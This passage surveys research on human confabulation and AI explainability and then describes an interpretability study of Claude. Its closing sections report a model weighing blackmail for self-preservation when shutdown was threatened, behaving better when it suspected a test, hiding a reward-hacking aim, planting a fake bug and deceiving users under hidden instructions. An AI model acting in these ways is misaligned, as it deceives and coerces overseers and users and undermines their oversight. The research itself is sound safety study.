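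Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness, and later studies found it outside the original experiment. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) swapped jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Detection rates vary considerably. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (2018), 60 participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (2018), people noticed 19% of swaps immediately and 61% at some point.

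Such a wide gap between noticing at once and noticing eventually may mean that people see the swap and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between photographs on a computer. The program swapped the chosen picture in 8 of 30 trials. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time, but when the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong, participants identified 84%. Ten participants had never mentioned a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the pictures anyway.

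The results were less clear in a second experiment, which used faces. Its 23 participants reported 60% of the swaps at the time, and later identified only 29% of those they had not reported. But their memory for the faces was poor, as they also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps they had reported. In both experiments, participants' pupils widened more after a swap than after an ordinary trial, even when they said nothing. This shows that the brain registered something unexpected. Grassi and colleagues also treat it as conclusive evidence that people notice swaps without reporting them, but wider pupils don't prove that the person was aware of the swap.

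These experiments also made swaps easier to notice than the original did, because they used more swaps, involved no sleight of hand and showed each picture for five seconds before anyone had to speak. We therefore can't use them to estimate how many of the 2005 participants noticed a swap but kept quiet. They do show that the low detection rates exaggerate how little people know about their choices. Participants in both experiments were also more likely to report a swap if they had been confident in their choice. This fits the claim in the title of *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) that people confabulate this way when weak internal evidence supports their decisions. Someone who barely preferred one face may have had no definite reason to give for choosing it.

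The new results are only partly reassuring for anyone relying on the explanations. A participant who notices the swap and justifies the wrong picture anyway knows their own mind but still gives the listener a false reason.

### Split-brain patients

The most dramatic cases of confabulation come from people treated for severe epilepsy with surgery that cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech and receives information from the right side of the visual field, while the right half receives information from the left side. From the 1960s onwards, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues used this division to give information to one half at a time.

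In one experiment, a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and the right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. Asked to choose matching pictures, the patient pointed to a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The patient explained that the claw went with the chicken and the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. *A little history goes a long way* (2020) describes a patient who read the command "stand up" with his right hemisphere and stood. When asked why, he answered, "Oh, I needed to stretch." Gazzaniga attributed such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that makes sense of whatever the body has done.

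Researchers have since revised the picture of two sealed-off halves. *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by scientists who disagree about these patients, reports that the patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in the visual field, and can answer with either hand. A patient who claimed to have seen "nothing" on the left may have meant that they could not name it. Results also differ between patients, and surviving connections may matter a great deal. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues) found the usual deficits after complete cuts but none in a patient who had kept a small part of the corpus callosum. *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium in March 2026, still listed whether a split brain means a split mind as an unresolved question.

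Whether the patient has one mind or two, the experimenters know that he stood up because of the command, and he gave a different reason without hesitation. It is less certain how far this applies to other people, because the patients are few and their brains are unusual. The cases show that people can explain their actions fluently without the relevant information, but not how often healthy people do so.

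### Observing a mind or interpreting it

Many philosophers have held that people have privileged access to their own minds. On the strongest version, usually associated with Descartes, a person cannot be wrong about what they are currently thinking. On a more modest version, people know their own thoughts directly, without inferring them from behaviour, and therefore usually know them better than anyone else.

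The philosopher Peter Carruthers rejects even the modest version for beliefs, judgements and decisions. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people work out their own attitudes with the same mental faculty they use to understand others. This faculty receives only sensory material, such as sights, feelings, mental images and inner speech, because he thinks that is what the brain broadcasts widely in a "global workspace". On his account, a woman who silently says to herself "I should leave" has to interpret the words as a decision, much as she would if a friend said them aloud. She does this so quickly that it feels like direct knowledge.

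Confabulation is central to the case for this view. If people normally observed their reasons directly, they should be able to tell when they were only guessing, but their explanations of swapped choices sound as confident as their explanations of real ones. Participants in the rental and film study did better than the observers, but Carruthers can reply that they were interpreting with better evidence, because they had access to their own feelings and inner speech while choosing. Morris and colleagues consider direct introspection more plausible, but they accept that memories of past choices or personal theories might also have helped. The result is evidence that self-reports contain something an outsider couldn't guess, but it does not settle whether people observe their minds or interpret them.

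Both sides can largely agree on where self-reports are reliable. Even Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know the content of their minds better than observers do, including what they are attending to, what they feel, what they think of something and what they plan to do. Self-reports are less reliable about the process that produced the content. For example, someone asked for their mother's maiden name can give it at once but can't say how they retrieved it.

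People explain their own feelings and actions more accurately when the cause is obvious and plausible. Someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting them will give the right reason. Stockbrokers and other professionals who were taught explicit rules can also describe to some extent how they weigh evidence, though they may be remembering the rules rather than observing themselves apply them. People are worst at noticing influences that seem irrelevant, such as the order in which they saw the options.

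### What follows for AI

People draw at least three conclusions about AI from the human case, and the evidence does not support them equally.

The safest conclusion is that a mind can work well with only a rough description of itself. Every healthy adult is an example, and split-brain patients are a striking one. According to de Haan and colleagues, these patients behave normally in social settings and report feeling unchanged after the operation, even though they can miss the causes of their own actions in the laboratory. So a system can be capable without detailed knowledge of its own workings. This is little evidence about whether it is safe, because a system with only a rough description of itself could have good or bad goals.

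In everyday life, a coarse description of someone's mind can be enough for cooperation. Partners mostly need to know what someone intends to do, and people report their plans better than they report the causes of their preferences. If a colleague promises to send a file by six, it hardly matters why they chose six. But none of these experiments measured cooperation, and people who cooperate have more to go on than each other's explanations. They can check track records and punish broken promises, and people often bring their later behaviour into line with the reasons they have given. The human case therefore doesn't show that coarse descriptions would be enough without these supports.

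The experiments are the most direct evidence that self-descriptions can mislead. The errors are hard to catch because when the true cause seems implausible, people tend to name a plausible one instead. The shoppers' reasons would fail even the weak reading of the claim about AI, which requires only that reasons predict behaviour. If a shopper chose a pair for its finer weave, rearranging the identical pairs should not have changed which one she preferred. Lucie's lender could make the same mistake by blaming her debts when the decision depended on her postcode, and the wording of its answer would not reveal the error.

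### What a listener fills in

The comparison between people and machines can hide an important difference. People share a body plan, a long childhood among other people and, often, a culture, so a listener can fill in much of what a person's report leaves out. If a friend says "I'm tired", we expect her to be slower and more irritable than usual, and to recover after a night's sleep. She doesn't have to tell us this, and she may not know it about herself.

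Nisbett and Wilson give an example of how this depends on shared background. An 18-year-old may say that loud music made a party better, while a 40-year-old who imagines being there expects the music to make it worse. The older person can still predict the younger one's reaction by knowing what 18-year-olds like. In the study of rental choices, however, observers who were demographically closer to a participant were no better at working out what had mattered to that participant. Small differences in background may therefore matter little, at least for simple choices. But all the observers were human adults living in the United States, so the study can't show how well they would have understood something very different from themselves.

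When speaker and listener share a background, they may also share a false theory, which makes a false explanation sound right to both of them. The outsiders in the job-applicant study made the same mistakes as the women who had read the file, because both groups relied on the same theories.

A language model has no human body or childhood, but it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including people's explanations of what they do. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people draw on these same explanations when they describe themselves. A model trained on them should therefore be very good at giving reasons that sound human. But listeners won't have the advantage they have with each other unless the model's behaviour also follows from those reasons roughly as a person's would.

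Language models may resemble people in how they reason, because predicting human text rewards them for keeping track of what people believe and want. The experiment in which Claude counted a spider's legs suggests that models sometimes reason through the same concepts as people. But Claude also represents the number of characters in a line, and CLIP misclassified an apple because of a paper label. Few listeners would have guessed either from their knowledge of people. Training on human text gives a model much of people's shared vocabulary and culture, but it does not guarantee that the model's words have the same causes as a person's.

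Nisbett and Wilson's test of self-knowledge can be adapted to language models. Suppose a model explains one of its decisions, and a second model, trained on similar text, guesses the reasons from a description of the case. If the second model is just as accurate, the first model's explanation is not evidence of self-knowledge, even if it is correct. Experiments on machine introspection have to rule out the possibility that the model is guessing in the same way.

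## Whether a machine owes a fuller explanation than a person

Courts, employers and banks accept people's explanations of their decisions, even though people are often wrong about why they decided as they did. Some philosophers conclude that it would be unfair to demand more from a machine. They argue that if a loan officer may refuse Lucie a loan with a three-sentence explanation, a bank that uses an AI system should be allowed to do the same. Others think machines differ from people in ways that justify a higher standard.

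### The argument for a single standard

The best-known defence of holding machines and people to the same standard of explanation is *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, by Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018). They support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but object to what some proposals would include in it. For example, draft guidelines from the engineering body IEEE raised the possibility of systems that provide data "illuminating the cognitive processes leading to" their conclusions. A judge explains a sentence by giving reasons, and nobody asks for a description of what happened in the judge's brain.

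Such reasons belong to what philosophers call practical reason, which concerns whether an action is justified. Even someone who spent months choosing a house can usually explain the choice in a few sentences, by naming the deciding factor and saying why it mattered. Zerilli and colleagues argue that official decisions have the same form, and that unnecessary technical detail makes them harder to understand. They therefore want explanations of machine decisions to take Dennett's intentional stance too.

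They also argue that human decisions are no more transparent than those of machines. For example, they quote a researcher who says that human credit checkers rely heavily on first impressions, so a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance of a loan than an unshaven, dishevelled one. A loan officer who judges people this way is unlikely to give appearance as the reason for a decision.

This comparison supports holding people and machines to the same standard, but it doesn't establish what that standard should be. If loan officers reject applicants for how they look and then cite their income, applicants have grounds to demand better explanations from them too. We may accept human explanations only because we can't get anything better. A bank can rerun a model's decision with one detail changed, but it can't make its loan officer forget Lucie and judge her again in smarter clothes.

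### Short reasons that predict

*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, a later paper by Zerilli, one of the team, argues that people can often judge whether a decision was justified if its explanation is brief and predicts, much better than chance, what the system will do with new inputs. If a council banned tall buildings, residents would learn much more from a statement that the council believed the ban would protect local recreational facilities than from scans of the councillors' brains. Prediction can check an explanation because a factor that really produced a decision should produce it again in the same circumstances.

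Explanations of neural networks can meet both conditions. Researchers found that one image classifier labelled an animal a wolf rather than a husky if there was snow in the picture. That explanation is short, predicts the classifier's answers, and lets anyone see that the reason is bad. Short explanations can also work for systems that look complicated. One American tool for predicting reoffending used 137 variables, but researchers could predict its results from an offender's age and number of previous convictions.

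The approach is weaker when several factors are correlated. Zerilli describes a tool that uses age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in its data. An explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading, but Zerilli still considers it valuable as long as it predicts the scores. It might help someone investigating discrimination, but a similar error could harm Lucie. Suppose her bank attributes its refusal to her low income, when the system actually used her postcode, where incomes are usually low. The explanation would predict most decisions correctly. But if Lucie found a better-paid job and applied again from the same address, the system would refuse her again.

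Zerilli could reply that the explanation has then failed to predict, which is one of the situations where he thinks people need to know more about a system's design. But nobody would notice the failure until someone tested an applicant who broke the pattern.

Zerilli also recognises situations that call for more than a brief explanation. Engineers need design-level knowledge to repair malfunctions and improve performance, and very simple systems should perhaps come with full explanations. In other cases people know the system's reason but can't tell whether it is a good one. For example, a medical system might predict that patients with asthma will recover better from pneumonia than other patients. They probably do so because doctors treat them more aggressively, and anyone who doesn't know this can't properly judge the system's advice. Looking deeper into the network may not help, because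 the missing information is about how hospitals treat these patients.

All of this assumes that the systems have no deceptive motives. Zerilli contrasts them with a parole officer who secretly stands to gain from a prisoner's release, and whose decisions remain obscure until someone exposes the real motive. The assumption is reasonable for a network that only produces a risk score, but less so for a language model that plans and acts over many steps, because developers are still trying to find out whether such models have hidden aims. If they might, Zerilli's example suggests that their stated reasons would not be enough to explain their decisions.

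### Explaining ourselves without neuroscience

Cappelen and Dever offer a more radical argument against looking inside. In their version of Lucie's story, the bank shows her a diagram of its credit-scoring network, with ten layers of 128 neurons, and lets her watch the calculation that gives her a score of 550. She points to a neuron whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number says about her creditworthiness. The bank has no useful answer. Their argument can be set out in three steps:

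1. People explain and justify their decisions without knowing anything about the computational structure of their brains.
2. So this kind of knowledge is unnecessary for explaining a decision.
3. It is therefore irrelevant, and researchers who study a network's computations in order to explain its decisions are making a mistake.

Cappelen and Dever are more cautious about the third step than the second, calling it "exceedingly tempting". It fits their view that a state's meaning depends on its history and surroundings. On this view, 550 is a judgement of creditworthiness because programmers trained the network to match human credit assessors' scores and banks use the result as a credit score. With different training data, the same starting network could have learned to guess people's favourite films.

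The second step is plausible if explaining a decision means giving reasons for it, but the third doesn't follow. A driver can manage without knowing how an engine works, yet that knowledge is relevant when the car won't start. Human explanations also refer to something internal. A loan officer who says "I refused her because I thought she would default" is claiming to have held that belief and acted on it. The officer doesn't need to know which neurons were involved, but the explanation is false if the officer didn't hold that belief or if it didn't affect the decision.

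The argument therefore counts against explanations based on individual neurons and weights, but not against every explanation of a model's inner workings. By swapping "spider" for "ant" inside Claude, researchers learned something about its reasoning that most people can understand, without having to explain what each number did.

Internals also remain relevant despite the point about meaning. Training history might determine that a certain pattern in the network stands for missed payments, but not whether that pattern lowered Lucie's score. Similarly, English speakers collectively determine what "debt" means, but we have to read a letter to find out whether it mentions debt. The bank could investigate by changing the pattern inside the network, or by changing the missed payments in Lucie's application and running it again. The second method doesn't require looking inside the network, so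 Cappelen and Dever are right that a useful explanation sometimes needs no knowledge of its structure.

They think Lucie is entitled to more than an assurance that the algorithm is reliable. Their theory explains how a network's output could mean that she is high risk, but they acknowledge that it gives her no way to find out why.

### When the design is the explanation

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue for a double standard using the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. An automated system relied heavily on a single sensor that measured the plane's angle. When the sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was pointing too high and "decided" to correct it. This description is accurate, but it leaves out the design flaw that allowed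 one faulty sensor to cause a disaster.

Günther and Kasirzadeh call this the argument from determination, because a system's design determines its "beliefs" and many different designs could produce the same belief. They accept that design matters for people as well. Someone with coprolalia, a symptom of some neurological disorders, swears involuntarily, and we attribute this to the disorder, not to a desire to insult people. But researchers can rarely explain human decisions this way, because they know too little about how the brain produces beliefs and intentions. They usually have better access to an algorithm's design. Developers can also change an algorithm much more easily than anyone can change a brain, which makes them more responsible for what it does. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we should hold algorithms to a higher standard by default, although other considerations can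 outweigh this. They also briefly mention that people have a right to privacy that may protect them from intrusive scrutiny, while machines have no such right.

Part of this disagreement disappears once we ask who needs the explanation. Zerilli agrees that engineers must understand a system's design to deal with malfunctions, but his main concern is whether people can judge if a decision was justified. Halina (2023), in *Intentional and mechanistic explanation in the context of AI*, argues that neither kind of explanation is always right, and that knowledge of inner workings is often useful when people want a scientific explanation.

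But the person affected by a decision may need to know about a malfunction too. Suppose the bank's system uses a faulty database that lists Lucie's debts as £40,000 when she owes £4,000. "The system believed that she had large debts" is true, but she also needs to know the source of that belief. She could reasonably ask a human loan officer the same question, and the officer could check the file. In this case the ordinary human standard already requires tracing a belief to its source, and for a machine that may mean examining its design.

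Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns what they call proper black boxes. They imagine a network that recognises dogs from 1,200 pixel values. One of its deciding features multiplies and divides powers of several pixel values, and the result matches no human concept. They argue that we can't say what the network "believes" about this feature, so we can't explain its output from the intentional stance. A second program might produce an approximate explanation in everyday words, but nobody could check whether it captured the actual reasons for the network's output, so only an explanation of the design is left.

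Defenders of the intentional stance can reply that Dennett ascribes beliefs to a whole system and doesn't require each internal feature to match one. If the network reliably recognises dogs, we can predict its answers without understanding its internal features. Günther and Kasirzadeh want an explanation that captures the real process, as the middle reading of the claim about AI requires, while Zerilli accepts the weak reading and asks only that reasons predict behaviour.

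If a feature means nothing to anyone, an explanation of the design won't help Lucie much either, because it would give her a formula instead of a reason. A bank that can offer only a formula might do better to choose a different system for loans. Asking it to switch systems demands more than asking it for a fuller explanation.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects a single standard for people and machines because he thinks human opacity is less dangerous, not because he thinks people are more transparent. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are similar from one person to the next, while AI systems change quickly and differ in their training data and goals. A prejudiced loan officer will probably be prejudiced in familiar ways, but an AI system could find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Hill adds that we shouldn't entrust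 decisions to people with such unfamiliar minds either. His position therefore amounts to a single standard, under which decision-makers owe more transparency when their hidden processes are less stable, uniform and safe. If that standard is right, a long record of stable behaviour could reduce how much explanation a machine owes.

### Giving a reason as making a commitment

People and machines may also differ in what happens after they give a reason. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) draws on the idea of "mindshaping", that people who describe their own minds partly commit themselves to living up to the description. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with equally little experience, colleagues will probably criticise her for inconsistency. She therefore has a motive to make experience count in later decisions,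 even if something else caused the first one.

Peters contrasts this with AI systems in which one model makes a decision and another explains it. LIME, a well-known explainer, changes parts of the input, observes how the decision changes, and fits a simple model to the results. It has no influence on the model it explains. If the explainer attributes a prediction of reoffending to age when it was based on ethnicity, the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. A person who gave age as the reason might start to rely on age. Peters also points out that letting the explainer control the decisions would defeat the purpose of using the more complex and accurate model.

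Suppose a loan officer refuses Lucie because of her postcode but blames her debts, and then tries to be consistent with that explanation by giving debts more weight. This kind of self-regulation may make the explanation useful to Lucie if she pays off her debts and reapplies. But the explanation is still false about the first refusal, as Peters accepts, so it doesn't help her challenge that decision.

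The evidence that people regulate themselves in this way is suggestive but incomplete. Peters cites follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments with swapped photographs. When participants later saw the same pairs of faces, they tended to choose the one they had mistakenly defended. In a 2018 study, Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their political opinions, and many then defended the opposite view. The shift remained a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for that view.

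These studies show that people stick to choices and opinions they have defended, but not that they apply their stated reasons to new cases. Someone who praised a smile in one photograph might not choose smiling faces later. As evidence that people do act on their stated reasons, Peters relies mainly on the observation that people criticise inconsistency but seldom need to, which suggests that most people are fairly consistent. However, criticism may also be rare because few people can notice inconsistency. Lucie, for example, sees only her own application. Peters expects human reasons to be most reliable where others check a person's decisions, as in medicine and the courts. He notes that he knew of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict decisions.

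Peters also warns that because people are used to speakers who try to live up to their words, they may trust AI explanations that sound human. Such an explanation could seem more trustworthy than it is, even if every sentence in it is plausible.

### How to tell whether a machine keeps to its reasons

Peters's argument applies most clearly to systems with a separate explainer. A language model can write both the decision and the explanation, and the explanation then becomes part of the input for its next answer. The explanation can therefore influence later decisions, but this doesn't prove that the model regulates itself as a person might.

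Researchers could test this by adapting the choice-blindness experiments. They would give a model a borderline loan application and, after it refused, insert a randomly chosen reason into its answer, such as high debt or a short employment history. They would then give it new applications from people with either high debt and a long employment history or low debt and a short one. If the model was stricter about debt after "high debt" was inserted than after "short employment history" was, the inserted reason must have influenced its later decisions. Because the reason was chosen at random, it could not just have described a tendency the model already had.

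That result could still reflect suggestibility rather than commitment, because language models are often swayed by whatever text they are given. To test this, the researchers would need a comparison in which the same sentence appeared as a remark by a different lender. If the model followed that lender's reason just as closely, suggestibility would explain the result.

How long the effect lasted would also matter. A loan officer may remember what she told Lucie last month, but a model starting a new conversation can't access its earlier explanation unless someone has stored it. The bank could keep these explanations and supply them with each new application, though the consistency would then depend partly on the bank. Developers could also try to create a more lasting link through methods such as counterfactual reflection training, which uses a model's reflections to influence its behaviour.

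Another test would be to show the model two of its decisions that conflict with its stated reason. A model that regulates itself should correct the faulty decision or withdraw the reason, and then behave differently in later cases. If it only produces another plausible excuse, Lucie has no more reason to rely on its explanations than before. Passing these tests would remove the difference that Peters describes, but the model could still be unfair, since it could consistently apply a bad reason.

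### What European law requires

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that involve high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most systems for assessing creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If Lucie's case met these conditions, she could ask her bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

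This is closer to what Zerilli and colleagues recommend than to a diagram of the network. It still seems to rule out an explanation that is merely plausible, because a factor that played no part in the decision can hardly be one of its main elements. The right also covers final decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output, according to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*. But it doesn't cover a customer whose loan officer used no AI. To that extent the article creates a double standard, although other laws may entitle that customer to reasons.

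It is not entirely clear when Lucie could start using this right. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and its amended article on dates, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. However, the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) confirms that the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. The postponed sections include most of the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that Article 86 has no practical effect on its lending system until that date, even though the article is already in force.

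## The words a model is ready to say: the Jacobian lens

The experiment in which researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. Their study is the most direct evidence that language models already contain high-level representations people can read. These representations emerged in training without anyone designing them, and the researchers found them by following a theory about the human brain.

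### A theory from neuroscience

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in a 1988 book, describes the brain as many specialised processors, for tasks such as seeing and moving, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. A piece of information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared channel, the workspace, where many processors can use it. Someone who smells burning can mention it, keep it in mind while looking for the cause, and decide to leave the building. They can't do any of this with the signals that keep them balanced as they walk. Carruthers uses the same theory to argue that people have to interpret their own inner speech.

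Conscious access in this sense concerns only what information can be used for, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it involves experience. They borrow five marks of access from humans. People can report what is in the workspace, call it to mind or dismiss it on purpose, reason with it, and reuse it in many tasks. The workspace is also selective, because most of what the brain does never enters it.

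The researchers searched Claude only for representations with the first mark, which they call "verbalizable". They then tested whether those representations also had the other four. This makes the results more informative than if they had selected representations that had all five.

### From an activation to a list of words

The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words. It works like this:

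1. Take a text, a token in it and a layer of the model. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream at that point would change each number in the residual stream after the last layer, both at that token and at every later one. Mathematicians call such a table of effects a Jacobian.
2. Do the same for other tokens and for a thousand texts like those the model learned from, then average the tables. The average, J, is a single table for that layer.
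3. To read an activation h from that layer, multiply it by J. This one multiplication stands in for all the layers that would normally follow.
4. Finish as the model itself does. Rescale the result ("norm"), multiply it by the table W_U that gives every token a score, and convert the scores into percentages ("softmax").

In symbols, with E for the average over texts, over positions t and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

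`J = E[ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t) ]`

`lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))`

The averaging separates what the model could say from what it is about to say. If the text asks about legs, a state that represents a spider pushes the model towards "eight". In most other texts, that state doesn't push it towards "eight", but does make it slightly more likely to say "spider" at some point. Averaging over a thousand texts shrinks the effects specific to one context and leaves the general tendency.

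To see the arithmetic, suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of three words, "spider", "eight" and "rugby", and its activations have only two numbers. After the last layer, the score for "spider" is five times the first number, "eight" is five times the second, and "rugby" is minus five times the first. At an earlier layer the activation is (1, 4), and we want to know what it stands for.

We compute Jacobians on four texts. Raising the earlier layer's second number by 1 raises the final first number by 1 in all four, which favours "spider". In one text, a question about legs, it also raises the final second number by 2, which favours "eight". It doesn't change the final second number in the other three, so the average effect on that number is 0.5. Raising the earlier layer's first number by 1 always raises the final second number by 1 and does nothing else. J therefore has the rows (0, 1)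 and (1, 0.5).

Multiplying (1, 4) by J gives 4 for the first number and 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 for the second. In this example, "norm" divides both by √(4² + 3²) = 5, giving 0.8 and 0.6. The scores are then 4 for "spider", 3 for "eight" and −4 for "rugby". Softmax converts these to 73%, 27% and almost nothing, so the lens ranks "spider" first.

If we used the Jacobian from the question about legs alone, the result would be (4, 9) before rescaling, and "eight" would get 93%. That may be a good guess at the next word, but it doesn't show the concept the model used to reach it. An older method, called the logit lens, leaves out J altogether. In this example it would give "eight" 97%, because the earlier layer stores its information in different places from the last one. In real models, the logit lens works well near the last layer and worse in earlier layers.

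The same calculation gives each word its own pattern of numbers at each layer, called its lens vector. Researchers can subtract one lens vector from an activation and add another, which is how they replaced "spider" with "ant". Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be made by combining a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25.

### Testing the five marks

To test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could report what it was thinking of, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, "Soccer" appeared in the lens's list of words. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. This is not very surprising, because the method is designed to find patterns that make the model say particular words.

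In a harder test, the researchers extracted representations of concepts without the lens, by recording Claude's activations after requests to talk about each concept. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the variance (the variation in the numbers), and a remainder, which held the rest. They scaled the two parts to the same size and used each to swap one item for another. The J-space part brought the new item into Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

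Claude showed deliberate control when it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens listed "orange", although the sentence had nothing to do with fruit. When Claude was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens listed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven".

Claude was much worse at avoiding a thought. The researchers told it not to think about each of 40 things, and the forbidden concept appeared nearly every time. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of these trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the same model before its training as an assistant. These words might mean that Claude notices its lapses, but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they might be a response to the instruction instead.

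To test reasoning, they extended the spider experiment to 50 questions with an unspoken middle step. Swapping that step for another changed the top answer to match in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, whereas both should take effect at the same depth if the pattern for "ant" simply has some "6" mixed into it. The steps also appeared in order during mental arithmetic. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top-ranked number was first 21, then 42, then 49.

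To test flexible reuse, the researchers tried the same swap on several questions. After they replaced Claude's internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China", Claude answered questions about France's capital, language and continent with China's. This was one of the better cases. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Most failures came where the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens, as number words did. Claude may handle small numbers elsewhere, or its patterns for them may not match the words.

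Selectivity matters most for the claim about legible AI, because it concerns what the lens can't be used to control. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and used the lens to swap "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

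An experiment with line lengths gave a similar result. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place without any number appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and Claude answered 46. When they replaced the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, Claude answered 65, but the line breaks did not move. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* describes this as two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for reporting and flexible reasoning.

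### What Claude can do without the J-space

The researchers also suppressed the space as a whole. At every token, they erased the ten strongest lens vectors across a range of layers, except those for words Claude was likely to say next. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from almost perfect to almost zero.

Claude still wrote fluently, judged whether a review was positive, spotted ungrammatical sentences, found answers in a passage and did well on multiple-choice exams. Its analogies, summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5, and so did its answers to trivia questions that weren't multiple-choice. The tasks that need the J-space therefore aren't simply those that require thinking rather than remembering, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will need it.

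Claude also coped much better with maths problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers think this is because the written steps hold intermediate results in place of the J-space. If so, the J-space and the chain of thought can partly substitute for each other, and a model that no longer needs to write a step down may still hold it internally.

The J-space explains at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations at any layer. It still has a large influence, because the next layer's processing amplifies lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random patterns. Some of the remaining variance comes from grammar and bookkeeping, such as tracking the length of a line, but most of the variance in Claude's representation of a concept like China also lies outside the J-space. Nobody has fully explained what the other 90% does.

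### Suspicions and plans that Claude doesn't write down

Developers would most like to read what a model doesn't say. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant and learned that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. The lens listed "leverage" as Claude read about the affair and "survival" as it read about the shutdown, along with "fake" and "fictional". Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the patterns for "fake" and similar words.

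This suggests that Claude behaved well partly because it recognised a test. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, questions this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Removing the patterns also makes Claude less likely to write that the scenario is a test (the share of runs in which it did so fell from 71% to 3%), and what Claude writes affects what it does next. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the silent suspicion from the effect of writing it down.

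In another case, other researchers had trained a model to exploit biases in the programs that score its answers and to hide that aim. The lens listed "reward" and "bias" even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. It never listed either word for a similar model without the hidden aim. Nanda found this impressive, but warned that such narrow training may make the topic come up more in a model's processing than it would in an ordinary model's.

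These cases show that the lens can help find problems, but not that it would find them all. Gurnee and colleagues expect that the lens could miss a misbehaviour if the model had practised it often enough for it to become as automatic as continuing a passage in Spanish.

### Changing what a model would say if interrupted

If Claude reasons with things it could say, then changing what it would say when asked should also change what it does when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method called counterfactual reflection training.

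The researchers had Haiku 4.5 start ten thousand tasks, interrupted each one partway through, and asked a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" While answering, the model could see twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to give the same answer without them. They never trained it on how to continue the task.

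In the tests that followed, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, planted one and now had to report on its progress. On a scale from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the fake bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The other test used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to mislead the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to increase fees. The deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mainly because the model more often refused and told the user about the instructions.

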